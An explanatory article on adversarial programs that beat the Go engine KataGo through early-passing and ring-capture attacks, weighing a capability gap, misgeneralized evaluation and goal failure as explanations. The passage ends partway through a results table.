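# Why superhuman Go engines lose to weak opponents: capability gap, misgeneralized evaluation or goal failure

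## Go, self-play engines and the disputed explanations

Go is a board game in which two players compete to control more of the board. Programs that learn through self-play, by playing against copies of themselves, overtook the best human players in the second half of the 2010s. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), first announced in November 2022, describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. These adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human novices. Strong amateurs have since learned one of the winning strategies and used it without computer help.

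There are three competing explanations. The first is a capability gap, meaning that the engine never learned a skill or concept that the lost positions require. The second is misgeneralized evaluation, meaning that it learned a rule for judging positions that holds in its training games but fails outside them. The third is goal failure, meaning that it competently pursues something other than winning under the rules in force. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of Go and of how such an engine selects a move.

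### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, or point, of a grid that is usually 19 lines by 19 (361 points). Black moves first. Stones of one colour that stand next to each other along the lines form a connected group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A liberty counts once, however many of the group's stones touch it. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. The ko rule forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position, so the players cannot capture and recapture the same stone forever.

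Whether a group can escape capture depends mostly on eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small cluster of them, that a group encloses. An opposing stone inside a one-point eye would have no liberties, so the opponent can play there only if the move takes the group's last liberty and captures it. The opponent can therefore capture a group with only one such eye after filling all its outside liberties. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both with one move. A group is alive if its owner can prevent its capture by answering correctly, and dead if its owner can no longer save it. A false eye is an enclosed point that looks like an eye, but the stones around it do not connect with each other elsewhere, so the opponent can threaten to capture some of them and force the owner to fill the point.

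Two opposing groups often surround each other when neither has two eyes, so one must capture the other to live. In the simplest case, counting liberties shows who will win this capturing race. If each group has four, the side to move wins, but a group with five liberties against four wins whoever moves first. A player who is ahead on the count does best to play somewhere more useful, but can lose the group by doing so if the count is wrong.

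A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, a player gets one point for each stone on the board and one for each empty point that only that player's stones enclose. White also gets komi, a fixed bonus for moving second, commonly 6.5 or 7.5 points. If Black ends with 185 points and White with 176, a komi of 7.5 brings White to 183.5, and Black wins by 1.5. Human players usually stop without capturing dead stones, then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp-Taylor rules, written for computers, have no such step and score the final board as it stands.

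### How the engine chooses a move

Rules this simple are easy to program, and in principle a computer could search every line of play to its end, but the game is too large. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, estimates that a game has around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly 10^360 nodes. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, combined a limited search with neural networks that had learned to recognize good moves and good positions. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from self-play alone, without the human game records on which AlphaGo had first trained, and AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and shogi. Engines that use this method are called AlphaZero-style engines.

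Such an engine has one neural network with two main outputs, the policy head and the value head. For a given position, the policy head assigns a probability to each move, in effect shortlisting the moves worth examining, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. The engine can play straight from the policy head, but it becomes much stronger when both heads guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time.

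Each step of the search, a playout, starts from the current position and walks down the tree until it arrives at a position that the tree does not yet contain. The engine adds that position, runs the network on it, and averages the new value into every position along the path. At each fork on its own turn, the walk takes the child position c with the highest score on a formula that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for KataGo:

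PUCT(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(playouts through all children) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value found so far at c and below it, P(c) is the policy head's probability for the move that leads to c, and N(c) is the number of playouts through c so far. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability but few playouts, and it shrinks as more playouts go through c. The search applies the same rule from the opponent's side on the opponent's turns, so it models the opponent as evaluating moves the way the engine does. When the playouts run out, the engine usually plays the move that received the most. The usual measure of search effort is visits, the number of positions the engine examines before each move.

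An invented example shows how this kind of search can inherit a mistake. Suppose one of the engine's groups is in danger. The policy head gives 90 per cent to a large move elsewhere and 1 per cent to the move that saves the group, and the value head rates the resulting positions at 0.98 and 0.97, where 1 is a certain win. After 100 playouts, 99 of them on the move elsewhere, adding the exploration bonus to each value gives that move 0.98 + 0.099 = 1.079 and the rescue 0.97 + 0.055 = 1.025, so the next playout also goes to the move elsewhere. The search starts to correct the mistake only when a line following that move gets close enough to the capture for the value head's rating to reflect it, and the move's average value begins to fall.

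This problem does not arise when a playout reaches the end of the game. Wang and colleagues explain that the search then uses the actual result, as scored by the game simulator, instead of the network's evaluation.

### What the network learns and what the code supplies

Training starts from random play. KataGo's author describes a feedback loop in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the teaching site Go Magic's edited version of a conversation on the podcast All Things Go. The network plays better with search than without it. The engine therefore plays many games against itself, searching at every move, and the network then trains to predict the moves chosen with search. The improved network makes the search better, and the loop repeats.

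The two heads learn from different records of these games. In the form that Wu gives, training minimises

L = −1.5 Σ z log ẑ − Σ π log π̂ + a penalty on large weights

where z is the actual result of the game, win or loss, and ẑ the value head's forecast of it; π is the share of playouts that the search gave to each move, and π̂ the policy head's prediction of that share. The policy head thus learns to anticipate the search, and the value head learns to anticipate the result. The second lesson is much the scarcer one, since a game contains many moves and has only one result.

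Ordinary program code applies the rules of Go, so the network does not have to learn them. The code determines exactly which moves are legal, when a group has lost its last liberty, when the game is over and who has won. It removes a captured group at the right moment even if the network has badly misjudged that group. Training teaches the network to predict which moves are worth considering and how the game is likely to end. A claim that KataGo "does not understand capture" can therefore only be about these predictions.

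The forecasts also depend on a particular opponent. Dean observes that an ideal value function would give the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent, but that there is no direct way to get data for that. AlphaGo's value network instead learned the chance that its self-play policy would win against itself, and KataGo's value head is similar. If two copies of the engine rarely reach some kind of position, the value head has few results from which to learn about it, even if a different opponent could reach it often. KataGo adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities at the start of each full search so that self-play sometimes tries unexpected moves, but this noise varies single moves and is unlikely to produce a plan that takes a hundred moves to prepare.

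### KataGo

Wu released the open-source engine KataGo in 2019. Its first main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games, with about a fiftieth of the computation that Facebook had used for ELF OpenGo, a comparable engine. Training has continued since, and Wang and colleagues put the total for the network they attacked at more than 15,000 processor-days. They estimate that this network, playing from its policy head without search, is about as strong as a top-100 European player; with search, it is much stronger than the best humans. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports. Shin had five hours of thinking time for the deciding game, and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Three games are a small sample, but the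 handicap gives some idea of the gap between KataGo and the best humans.

Several of KataGo's design features are relevant to the dispute. Its network is convolutional, so most layers compute their output at a point from that point and its close neighbours, and information about a distant stone has to cross the board layer by layer. Wu added global pooling, which feeds averages and maxima taken over the whole board into some of the layers. This helps the network judge who is ahead or whether there is a ko in the opposite corner, but it is less clear that it helps the network trace the outline of a particular group.

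KataGo's code also gives the network some precomputed facts. Its inputs mark stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, and areas that are pass-alive, meaning that the opponent could not capture the stones there even if their owner passed on every turn. The network has to compute liberty counts above three itself, which matters because one leading conjecture about the losses concerns a faulty count.

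A third feature is an extra training target: the network learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, as well as who will win. Wu argues that a player who loses because of one misjudged region learns little from the result alone, whereas an ownership target locates the error in that region. If KataGo had often met ring-shaped groups in self-play and misjudged them, it would have received large corrections specific to those groups. Its continued errors suggest either that such groups were very rare in its games or that the corrections failed to fix the misjudgment.

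The value head is trained mainly to predict the result under whichever rules apply. Komi and several rules vary between self-play games, and the network receives the current settings as input. As one small exception to the rule that only winning counts, KataGo has a slight built-in bias towards passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score. Wu included this bias to shorten the end of the game.

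### The two attacks

In the experiments, the victim is a KataGo network whose weights stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from its losses. The adversary can run the victim's network on any position during training and play, but it cannot inspect the weights, and it can make only legal moves in the game.

The pass attack wins by ending the game early. The adversary secures one corner and leaves a few stones in the large areas that the victim dominates. Any human opponent would call these stones dead. When the victim passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary's corner counts in full, but the victim gets no points for empty areas that also border an adversary stone.

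The cyclic attack wins by a real capture. The adversary forms a small group inside the victim's sphere of influence, and the victim surrounds it with stones that form a ring, or cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties while the victim plays elsewhere. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, this second encirclement begins at move 74. The victim could have saved the ring with simple moves up to move 189, but not after. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the victim still estimates a high chance of winning many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

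### Three explanations

The case for a capability gap begins with how elementary the missing knowledge seems. Liberties, living groups and dead groups are among the first things a beginner learns, in a game with few concepts. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer on the discussion forum LessWrong, therefore treats the attack as a discovery about concept learning. Its author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors must have learned these ideas robustly, but concluded that they had learned something similar that was good enough for training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, writing that the best engines "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". On this view, KataGo's strength elsewhere does not count against a capability gap, because a player can be superb at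 everything that self-play exercises and still have no usable concept of a ring.

If the fault is misgeneralized evaluation, the engine must have learned something in place of the correct concept, and Wu has offered the most specific account of what that is. In comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he suggests that a convolutional network would naturally count liberties by passing totals along a group from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from the east, it passes four to the west. This gives the right total for a group that branches like a tree, because every path ends, but on a ring the total can keep circulating and count the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might show six after one lap and twelve after two, so a group that is losing a capturing race by six to seven would seem to be winning comfortably.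 The engine would then play elsewhere, as a good player does when a race is already won.

Such a rule could survive millions of games because it is almost never wrong in them. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in real doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and the network handles them well. In a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that even where the faulty count should mislead the network, the group is often alive anyway by chance, so the error does no harm. He says he is more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation, a convolutional network plus scarce data, but has no direct evidence for the particular algorithm.

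In the podcast Go Magic published, Wu gives a second example of a shortcut that breaks on rings. By this shortcut, an eye is false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. Yet in a shape that players call the two-headed dragon, a group with two apparently false eyes lives. Each section of its ring touches both eyes, so the opponent cannot capture either section without filling both eyes. This shortcut treats a living ring as dead, whereas the faulty count overrates a ring that is about to die. The cyclic attack needs the second kind of error, so the direction of the engine's mistakes is evidence about which rule it is using.

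Goal failure looks most plausible for the pass attack. Between humans, the victim's pass would be sensible, since the opponent would concede the stray stones and the victim would win by a wide margin. One could therefore say that the victim is playing competently to win under human conventions, but in a match scored under different ones. Wang and colleagues mention that some observers have read the games this way, but reject the reading because they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. A separate objection, which does not concern the engine's goal, is that such wins result from the scoring rule and reveal little about strength at Go.

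There are fewer ways for a Go engine to have the wrong goal than there might be for another system, because the code that scores finished games and the main training target both reward winning under the rules in force. A wrong goal would therefore have to lie in what the learned heads steer play towards in practice. It would also be recognisable from the engine's forecasts. An engine that evaluates positions accurately but pursues the wrong goal should predict its defeat and still play towards it, whereas one that pursues the right goal but misjudges positions should predict a win.

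The three explanations lead to different expectations about four kinds of experiment, here applied to rings:

| Change | Capability gap | Misgeneralized evaluation | Goal failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine searches more | Helps where the search gets near the capture | The same | Little help; a deeper search serves the other aim |
| An edit opens the ring and leaves the fight as it was | Error goes only if the gap concerns rings alone | Error goes, because the rule is right again | Forecasts are accurate before and after |
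| Training includes the missing positions | Slow or patchy gains | Fast gains on similar positions, errors further out | No gain unless the target changes |
| The network has a different design | Gains if the old design could not express the concept | A different faulty rule, or the same one if the games teach it | No change |

The table makes the explanations look easier to separate than they are. More search cannot distinguish a capability gap from a misgeneralized evaluation, the first two columns, because in both cases the search gets the correct result from the game's code once it comes close enough to the capture. A new network design tests whether the fault comes from the architecture or the training games, but either source could produce either kind of failure. Edited positions and retraining are more informative, though even there the two explanations predict results that differ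 only in degree.

A missing concept can take the form of a wrongly generalized rule. Wu contrasts two procedures for counting a group's liberties. One collects the empty points next to the group into a set and counts them, while the other adds up liberties from stone to stone without recording which stones it has visited. With such a record, the second procedure would be equivalent to the first. Without it, a network that has learned the second procedure has a rule that fails on cyclic groups, and it also lacks the concept of a group's liberties as a set. Tseng and colleagues use both descriptions, writing of a missing feature and of self-play "learning a way to assess vulnerability of groups" that fails on cyclic ones.

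The remaining dispute between the two explanations is over how widespread the errors are. The LessWrong explainer distinguishes a mild possibility, in which KataGo almost has the right concepts apart from one or two bugs that further training could remove, from a worrying one, in which it has a huge number of miscalibrations and a new adversary can always find another. In the mild case, the errors should occur only with rings, make them look safer than they are, and disappear after training on a moderate number of examples. If KataGo instead judges neighbouring positions as badly as before after each repair, it is hard to argue that it has a general but faulty concept of a living group, and "capability gap" is a better description.

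## Evidence from the rules: wins by early passing

All three explanations require that KataGo really lost the games in question, which many Go players denied in the case of the first adversary. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) described this program in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of the paper on the attacks. It won almost every game against KataGo's network playing without search, but from positions that a human referee would have scored as an overwhelming win for KataGo. Whether KataGo lost at Go or only under an odd scoring procedure depends on how the rules treat dead stones and on which rules KataGo had trained to play.

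### Scoring with dead stones on the board

Under Tromp-Taylor rules, each stone on the final board scores one point for its colour. An empty point counts for a colour if the empty region containing it borders stones of that colour only. If the region borders both colours, its points count for neither. Stones count even if they could not survive further play, so a hopeless stone earns its owner a point and also stops the empty region next to it from counting for the opponent.

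In an invented game on a 9×9 board with a komi of 6.5, Black holds a corner worth 20 points, counting the stones and the empty points they enclose, and has four hopeless stones elsewhere. White has 14 stones, which wall off the corner and dominate the rest of the board but have no completed eyes. The remaining 43 points form one connected empty region that touches both White's stones and Black's four hopeless stones. White passes, then Black passes, which ends the game.

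| On the final board | Points | Tromp-Taylor | After removing dead stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's corner | 20 | Black | Black |
| Black's stray stones | 4 | Black | White |
| White's stones | 14 | White | White |
| Open points that touch both colours | 43 | Neither | White |
| Komi | 6.5 | White | White |
| Result | | Black wins, 24 to 20.5 | White wins, 67.5 to 20 |

The strays matter mainly because they stop White from scoring the open area. With one stray stone instead of four, Black would still win under Tromp-Taylor rules, by 21 to 20.5. White's only mistake was to pass. If White had played on, it would have had time to capture the strays, and if Black had kept passing, four more white stones anywhere in the open area would have put White ahead by 24.5 to 24.

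KataGo's self-play used a modified version of these rules. Before counting, the code removes stones in the opponent's pass-alive territory. An area is pass-alive territory for White if every white group that borders it is pass-alive and every point in it, with at most one exception, is next to such a group. The second condition leaves Black no room to build a living group there. The code therefore removes a black stone only if Black could not save it even if White passed for the rest of the game.

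White meets neither condition in the example. Black could eventually capture White's eyeless wall if White never answered, and the area is so open that many points lie away from any white stone. The modified rules therefore leave the stray stones on the board, and Black still wins by 24 to 20.5.

### How the pass attack works

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary with a variant of KataGo's method. It started from random weights and learned only from its own turns, so that it would learn to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so they first trained it against an older KataGo network and switched to a stronger one whenever it was winning more than half its games.

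The adversary also searches before it moves, so it must predict the victim's replies. The method that takes less computation draws them from the victim's policy head. This is exact for a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates the strength of one that searches. The accurate method runs the victim's own tree search at each position where it is the victim's turn, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

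After 34 million training steps, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest reliably rated network playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. One author, a beginner at Go, played the same adversary and beat it by a wide margin.

In a sample of 250 of these games, the victim passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent. On average the network predicted a win by 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. An error that large makes sense only if the network was counting most of the unsecured area as its own.

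A network of the same general kind can predict these results. When Wang and colleagues compared forecasts of the final score just before the end, the adversary's mean squared error was 3.18 and the victim's was 49,742, or typical errors of about 2 and 223 points. The adversary's network is also far smaller, with 6 blocks of layers to the victim's 40. Its accuracy shows that these networks can learn to predict the score in such positions. It does not show that the adversary has a better general grasp of scoring, because the adversary trained on games against this victim. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the victim errs because the games look very different from its self-play.

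Much cruder programs could exploit the same weakness. The team wrote several simple opponents by hand that passed after the victim did if that won the game. One played random moves along the edge of the board and won 45 per cent of its games as White against the newest network without search. An older and smaller KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to a program that chose its moves entirely at random.

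These simple programs won mostly through komi, the 6.5 points added to White's score. If nearly all the empty area touches both colours, each side scores little more than its stones. Both sides have about the same number of stones, so komi decides the game. The trained adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so it has learned to do more than scatter stones and wait.

The adversary trained against the newest network also learned tricks specific to that network. It won only about 22 per cent of its games against the older network that lost to random moves, while an adversary trained against the older network did better. Both networks pass too early, but in different positions. This is some evidence against a single faulty rule about when to pass, since such a rule should have made both networks pass too early in the same positions.

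### Why a little search cures the fault

The attack almost stops working once the victim looks even a few positions ahead. Against a victim with 8 visits, the adversary won 15 per cent of games using the low-compute forecast of the victim's replies and 88 per cent using the accurate one. At 16 visits, it won only 8 per cent even with the accurate forecast. Giving the adversary more search did not raise its win rate against the 8-visit victim. *Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the work, puts the attack's limit at around 8 visits.

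Search works so well here because the loss is only one move away. Suppose, with invented figures, that the value head gives White a 0.99 chance of winning after White passes. The first playout through the pass records that value. If Black also passes in the next playout, the game ends and the code scores the board as a loss for White, which counts as 0. The average for passing falls to about 0.5, while White's other moves stay near 0.99, so the search favors them. In the cyclic attack, the decisive capture can be dozens of moves away.

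A victim with 8 visits can still miss the danger, because the policy head also proposes Black's replies. If it gives Black's pass a low probability, the few playouts go to other replies, none of which ends the game. An adversary that runs the victim's search in advance can look for positions where this happens. That would explain the gap between 15 and 88 per cent.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo ranks within the world's top 750 players at 8 playouts a move and becomes superhuman somewhere beyond 128. On the later figures, the pass attack beats KataGo at professional strength but fails well before KataGo becomes superhuman.

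### The objection from human rules

Go players and programmers argued about the first version in a LessWrong thread that shares the paper's title, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. One commenter, who plays a lot of Go, said that in a match between people, Black would have to claim that the stray stones were alive. The players would then resume the game until they agreed about the whole board, and the claim would fail. Another, ChristianKl, argued that KataGo exists to serve human players and passes where they would want it to, even if a technical rule penalizes the pass. A third compared the result to announcing that five stones in a row win the game and then beating KataGo, which would not try to block the row.

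The last comparison fails because KataGo had trained under the rules of these matches but had never trained for five in a row. Wang and colleagues chose modified Tromp-Taylor rules because they expected KataGo to be strongest under them. No other setting was more common in its training. Wu told them that a few per cent of the training data used these exact rules, and that the share was perhaps 10 or 20 per cent if it included rule sets that differ only in details such as self-capture.

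The team had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play. One of these, friendlyPassOk, encourages KataGo to pass when the game seems nearly finished. Another uses a separate output of the network to predict which stones are dead, so that KataGo can propose their removal on a Go server. Most of the team's games ran through KataGo's command for matches between engines, which does not support such features.

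A small experiment shows that this precaution mattered. One of the paper's authors, a Go beginner, tried to copy the pass attack by hand and failed against KataGo under the paper's settings. With friendlyPassOk switched on, the same author beat a KataGo program on the Go server KGS by 18.5 points under Tromp-Taylor rules. Human-friendly passing therefore makes the attack easy enough for a beginner, but the trained adversary wins without it.

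One critic in the LessWrong thread made a more technical charge, that KataGo had trained under one set of rules and lost under another. According to Wu's paper on KataGo, players in self-play did not have to capture stones inside pass-alive territory, and the critic inferred that training on unmodified rules would have prevented the attack. After looking up the definition of pass-alive, the critic withdrew the charge and wrote that "the authors are right, I am wrong".

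The retraction's conclusion was right, but one step in its reasoning was wrong. The critic had checked whether the stray stones were pass-alive, but another commenter pointed out that the test applies to the stones surrounding them. In the published example the surrounding stones are not pass-alive, so the modification does not remove the stray stones, just as in the 9×9 game above. One of the paper's authors added that the victim would not have won the sample games under any area-scoring rules KataGo had ever supported. The matches had used the modified rules too, so there was no mismatch.

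ChristianKl also suggested that KataGo passes because it gives too little weight to the size of its wins, and that giving points more weight would make it capture the strays. This is unlikely to help. If the network already counts the strays as dead, capturing them doesn't raise its expected score. If it predicts that they will be scored as alive, it should also predict that passing loses, and the weight it gives to winning is enough to make it play on. The victim's forecast of a 134.5-point win fits the first case, where the error is in the expected score rather than the weight given to points.

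The remaining part of the objection is about how much KataGo could have learned from its training. The paper's author argued that self-play had trained the network to avoid this failure, because the network learns to imitate its own play with search, and search avoids the losing pass. A commenter replied that this holds only for positions that come up in self-play. The commenter suggested, without counting such positions, that boards with a large unsecured area and a few scattered lost stones may be rare in games between two copies of KataGo. This agrees with the conjecture in the paper.

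The commenter also doubted that the fault was worth fixing. In their view, training on such positions would either use network capacity that KataGo needs for ordinary play or make it reluctant to pass against people, and hardly anyone runs it with so few visits. This is a reasonable view of what KataGo's users need, but it doesn't explain why the network misjudges the positions, or settle the separate question of whether early passing reflects a human-friendly goal.

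### Wu's test and the changing win rates

Wu tried to reproduce the result soon after the announcement. According to the LessWrong thread, he confirmed that the adversary's positions made KataGo's network, without search, more likely to pass. But when he allowed KataGo even a tiny amount of search in positions where it had passed in the published games, it no longer passed. The thread lists three possible reasons for the discrepancy: the team had used an older version of KataGo, their changes to its code had broken something, or KataGo's own code for matches against itself contained a bug. Wu apparently found the third quite plausible.

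His test conflicted with the first version of the paper, where the pass attack had seemed to work even when the victim searched a good deal. Against a victim with 32 visits, the adversary in that version won 80 per cent of games when it forecast the victim's replies with the method that took less compute, and over 99 per cent with the accurate method. That version's claim of beating a "near-superhuman" KataGo rested on a 54 per cent win rate against a victim with 64 visits, when the adversary had 4,096. In later versions, an adversary with the same amount of training won only 8 per cent of games against a victim with 16 visits and almost none against one with 32.

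The revised figures are much closer to what Wu found. A fault in the match software that weakened the victim's search could have produced the high early numbers, though the closer agreement does not establish that it did. The results still differ at 8 visits, where the adversary wins most games if it models the victim accurately. Wu had tested positions from recorded games, whereas this adversary takes the victim's search into account when choosing its moves. Wang and colleagues note in the 2023 version that Wu later confirmed the vulnerability.

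By then the most prominent results came from a different attack. The main figures from the successive versions are as follows:

| Version | Adversary's win rate | Victim | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2022 | 99.9% | No search | Pass |
| First, 2022 | 54% | 64 visits | Pass |
| Intermediate | 99.8% | No search, early passing forbidden | Cyclic |
| Intermediate | 77.6% | 2,048 visits, free to pass | Cyclic |
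| 2023 | 99.9% | No search | Pass |
| 2023 | 15% or 88% | 8 visits | Pass |
| 2023 | 97.3% | With search, free to pass | Cyclic |

The two 99.9 per cent figures describe essentially the same result. The 54 and 97.3 per cent figures describe different ways of winning, so someone who read only the summaries might wrongly think that one attack had improved from winning just over half its games to winning nearly all of them. The pass attack turned out weaker than first reported, and the cyclic attack replaced it as the evidence against KataGo with search. The title changed from "professional-level" to "superhuman" with this shift.

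Before the pass attack, Timbers and colleagues had trained programs to beat fixed opponents, including an AlphaZero agent that played Go (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2020). Wang and colleagues first judged this agent much weaker than the original AlphaZero. After corresponding with its makers, they accepted it as a faithful copy and estimated its strength at anywhere from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. The wins against it may also have depended on early passing, in which case the scoring objection would apply to them too. The win rate doesn't show whether they did, but a rerun with early passing forbidden could.

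### Forbidding early passes

Wang and colleagues ran that test on KataGo. They changed the victim's code so that, after the search, it can pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. They also barred it from playing inside that territory. Without this second restriction, a victim that rated passing highest would have to choose among moves it rated poorly, and could fill its own liberties until it lost stones that had been safe.

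The pass attack then won none of 1,000 games in the main test and none of 1,600 in a longer one. Since the same adversary had won 99.9 per cent of games without the ban, early passing must have caused the losses. The network won once it had to play on, so the adversary's strange moves had not confused it so thoroughly that it would have lost anyway.

The ban on early passing is a poor remedy for ordinary use. It relies on a hand-written test for pass-alive territory, and it makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which is tiresome for a human opponent. FAR AI says the ban's purpose was to stop further adversaries from learning the same trick. A new adversary trained against KataGo with the ban in place learned the cyclic attack.

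The ban also has a flaw that could have produced false wins. In a seki, two opposing groups, neither with two eyes, share their last liberties. If two shared liberties remain, whoever fills one leaves their own group with a single liberty, and the opponent captures it on the next move. Both groups survive as long as both players stay away, so once the rest of the board is full, the players need to pass. The ban stops the victim from passing because the shared liberties are legal moves outside its pass-alive territory. It has to play there and lose a group that ordinary KataGo would have kept.

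An adversary that trains against the restricted victim could therefore learn to win by creating sekis, which would exploit the researchers' code rather than KataGo's judgment. This flaw cannot account for the cyclic adversary's wins, because the adversary also beats victims that are free to pass. In the intermediate version, it won 77.6 per cent of 500 games against such a victim with 2,048 visits, about the same share as against the restricted one. The later figure of 97.3 per cent also comes from games against a victim free to pass.

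Passing can also affect later results in less obvious ways. One adversary in the work of Tseng and colleagues fails if the victim uses conservativePass, a KataGo option that stops the search from assuming that KataGo's own pass will end the game. Because changing this one option defeats the adversary, its wins are poor evidence about how KataGo judges groups. They resemble the pass attack more than the cyclic attack, even though the victim is a newer network.

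### Which results the objection affects

Even in the pass attack, KataGo lost under rules that its training had included and its input specified, so it is wrong to object that it had not learned to play the game it lost. The weaker objection, that such wins reveal little about strength at Go, is largely right, because KataGo was far ahead by any human measure and only had to keep playing. This reduces the weight of the 99.9 per cent win rate against the network without search, the early 54 per cent win rate against 64 visits, the wins by random play, and the wins by the adversary that conservativePass defeats.

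The pass attack still shows that KataGo's value head can predict an almost certain win when, under the rules given in its input, one more pass would make the position a loss. The network plausibly learned to credit a player with an area containing only lost enemy stones. This is usually right, because the player can still capture them, but it is wrong if the game ends first. That would be a misgeneralized evaluation. But different triggers cause the error in different networks, which fits scattered gaps in knowledge equally well, and search corrects the error under either explanation.

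The objection does not apply to the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures a large group during play. Those stones leave the board before counting starts, so no agreement about dead stones could bring them back. The attack also works against a victim that cannot pass early. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* describes the cyclic exploit as difficult to defend against, unlike the pass exploit. The case that a superhuman engine can lose at Go itself therefore depends on the cyclic attack's captures.

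## Evidence from controlled matches: captures of ring-shaped groups

Wang and colleagues tested how well the cyclic attack works by running more than 4,000 games between the adversary that had learned it and one fixed KataGo network. They changed little except how much KataGo searched and whether it was free to pass.

### How the adversary trained

The training method was the same as for the pass attack. The adversary searched before each move in games against the frozen victim, and its network learned from its own turns in those games.

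The adversary's search draws the victim's replies from the victim's own policy head, so it favours different plans from KataGo's search. It keeps a plan that an ordinary search would drop after finding a sound reply, if this particular victim is unlikely to play that reply.

The search also averages values differently. For a move that leads to position c, the average is

V(c) = Σ w(x) v(x) / Σ w(x)

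where x runs over c and the positions the search has added below it, and v(x) is the adversary's own rating of x, or the actual result if the game has ended. The weight w(x) is 1 if the game is over or it is the adversary's turn, and 0 if it is the victim's turn. The adversary's network trains only on its own turns, which presumably makes its ratings of other positions unreliable.

The series of opponents, or curriculum, was much longer than for the pass attack. The adversary first faced eleven KataGo networks without search, from an early one with 6 blocks of layers to the strongest with 40. It then faced the strongest network with 2 visits, 4 visits and so on up to 131,072. It moved on to the next opponent after winning more than half its games, or more than three quarters once the victims used search. The adversary used a 6-block network and 600 visits throughout.

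The whole run took 2,223 processor-days, or 14 per cent of the team's estimate for the victim's own training. That estimate was a lower bound, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* later raised it from 15,881 to 21,681 processor-days, which reduces the adversary's share to about 10 per cent. The adversary trained on about a million games, under 2 per cent of the victim's 57 million. The adversary's games took more compute on average because the victim searched so heavily in the later ones.

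*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary won over 95 per cent of games against the victim network without search after 200 million training steps, but needed another 300 million to beat it reliably at 4,096 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied sample games from the run and found that the strategy changed in between. At about 220 million steps, the adversary was inducing the victim to build a large group with few liberties, amid many kos and single stones that the victim could capture immediately. The victim would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect its stones, and lose the whole group on the next move. Most of these groups were not rings, but rings became the usual target at about 270 million steps.

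The earlier trick suggests that the network misjudges more than rings, which favours a broad capability gap over a single faulty rule. But the trick won almost no games against a victim with 4,096 visits, because the capture came soon enough after the mistake for the search to foresee it. Rings may be one of several shapes that the network misjudges, and the one whose danger the search can miss for longest.

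### One game from opening to capture

In the game that Pelrine analysed most closely, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits and the passing ban, against a version of the adversary trained for 498 million steps. The adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90 per cent before move 10. A strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage from there.

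At move 20, White began to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead, but the attack does not require it to live. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, leaving the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because Black is so strong in the centre that it can apparently ignore moves there.

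Black surrounded the four white stones with stones that joined into a ring. The dead white stones filled space where the ring might have made eyes, and Black had no obvious reason to spend moves capturing them. From move 74, White used them as the inner side of a trap and built the outer side around the ring, which took more than 100 moves.

In such a position, the owner of the ring can usually escape by capturing the inner stones, breaking through the outer wall or connecting the ring to another group. Pelrine thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found a way out. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the engine instead tends to play small, slack moves elsewhere, like those AlphaGo chose when it was far ahead. Black missed its last chance at move 189, and the game ended 109 moves later with White ahead by 83.5 points.

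Losing a ring of 50 stones moves the score by about 100 points, because each captured stone had counted as a point for its owner, and the empty point it leaves usually counts for the opponent. In three sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary captured 51, 56 and 68 stones.

### Results of the matches

The adversary used 600 visits in all the main matches:

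| Victim's visits | Early passing | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Forbidden | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Allowed | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
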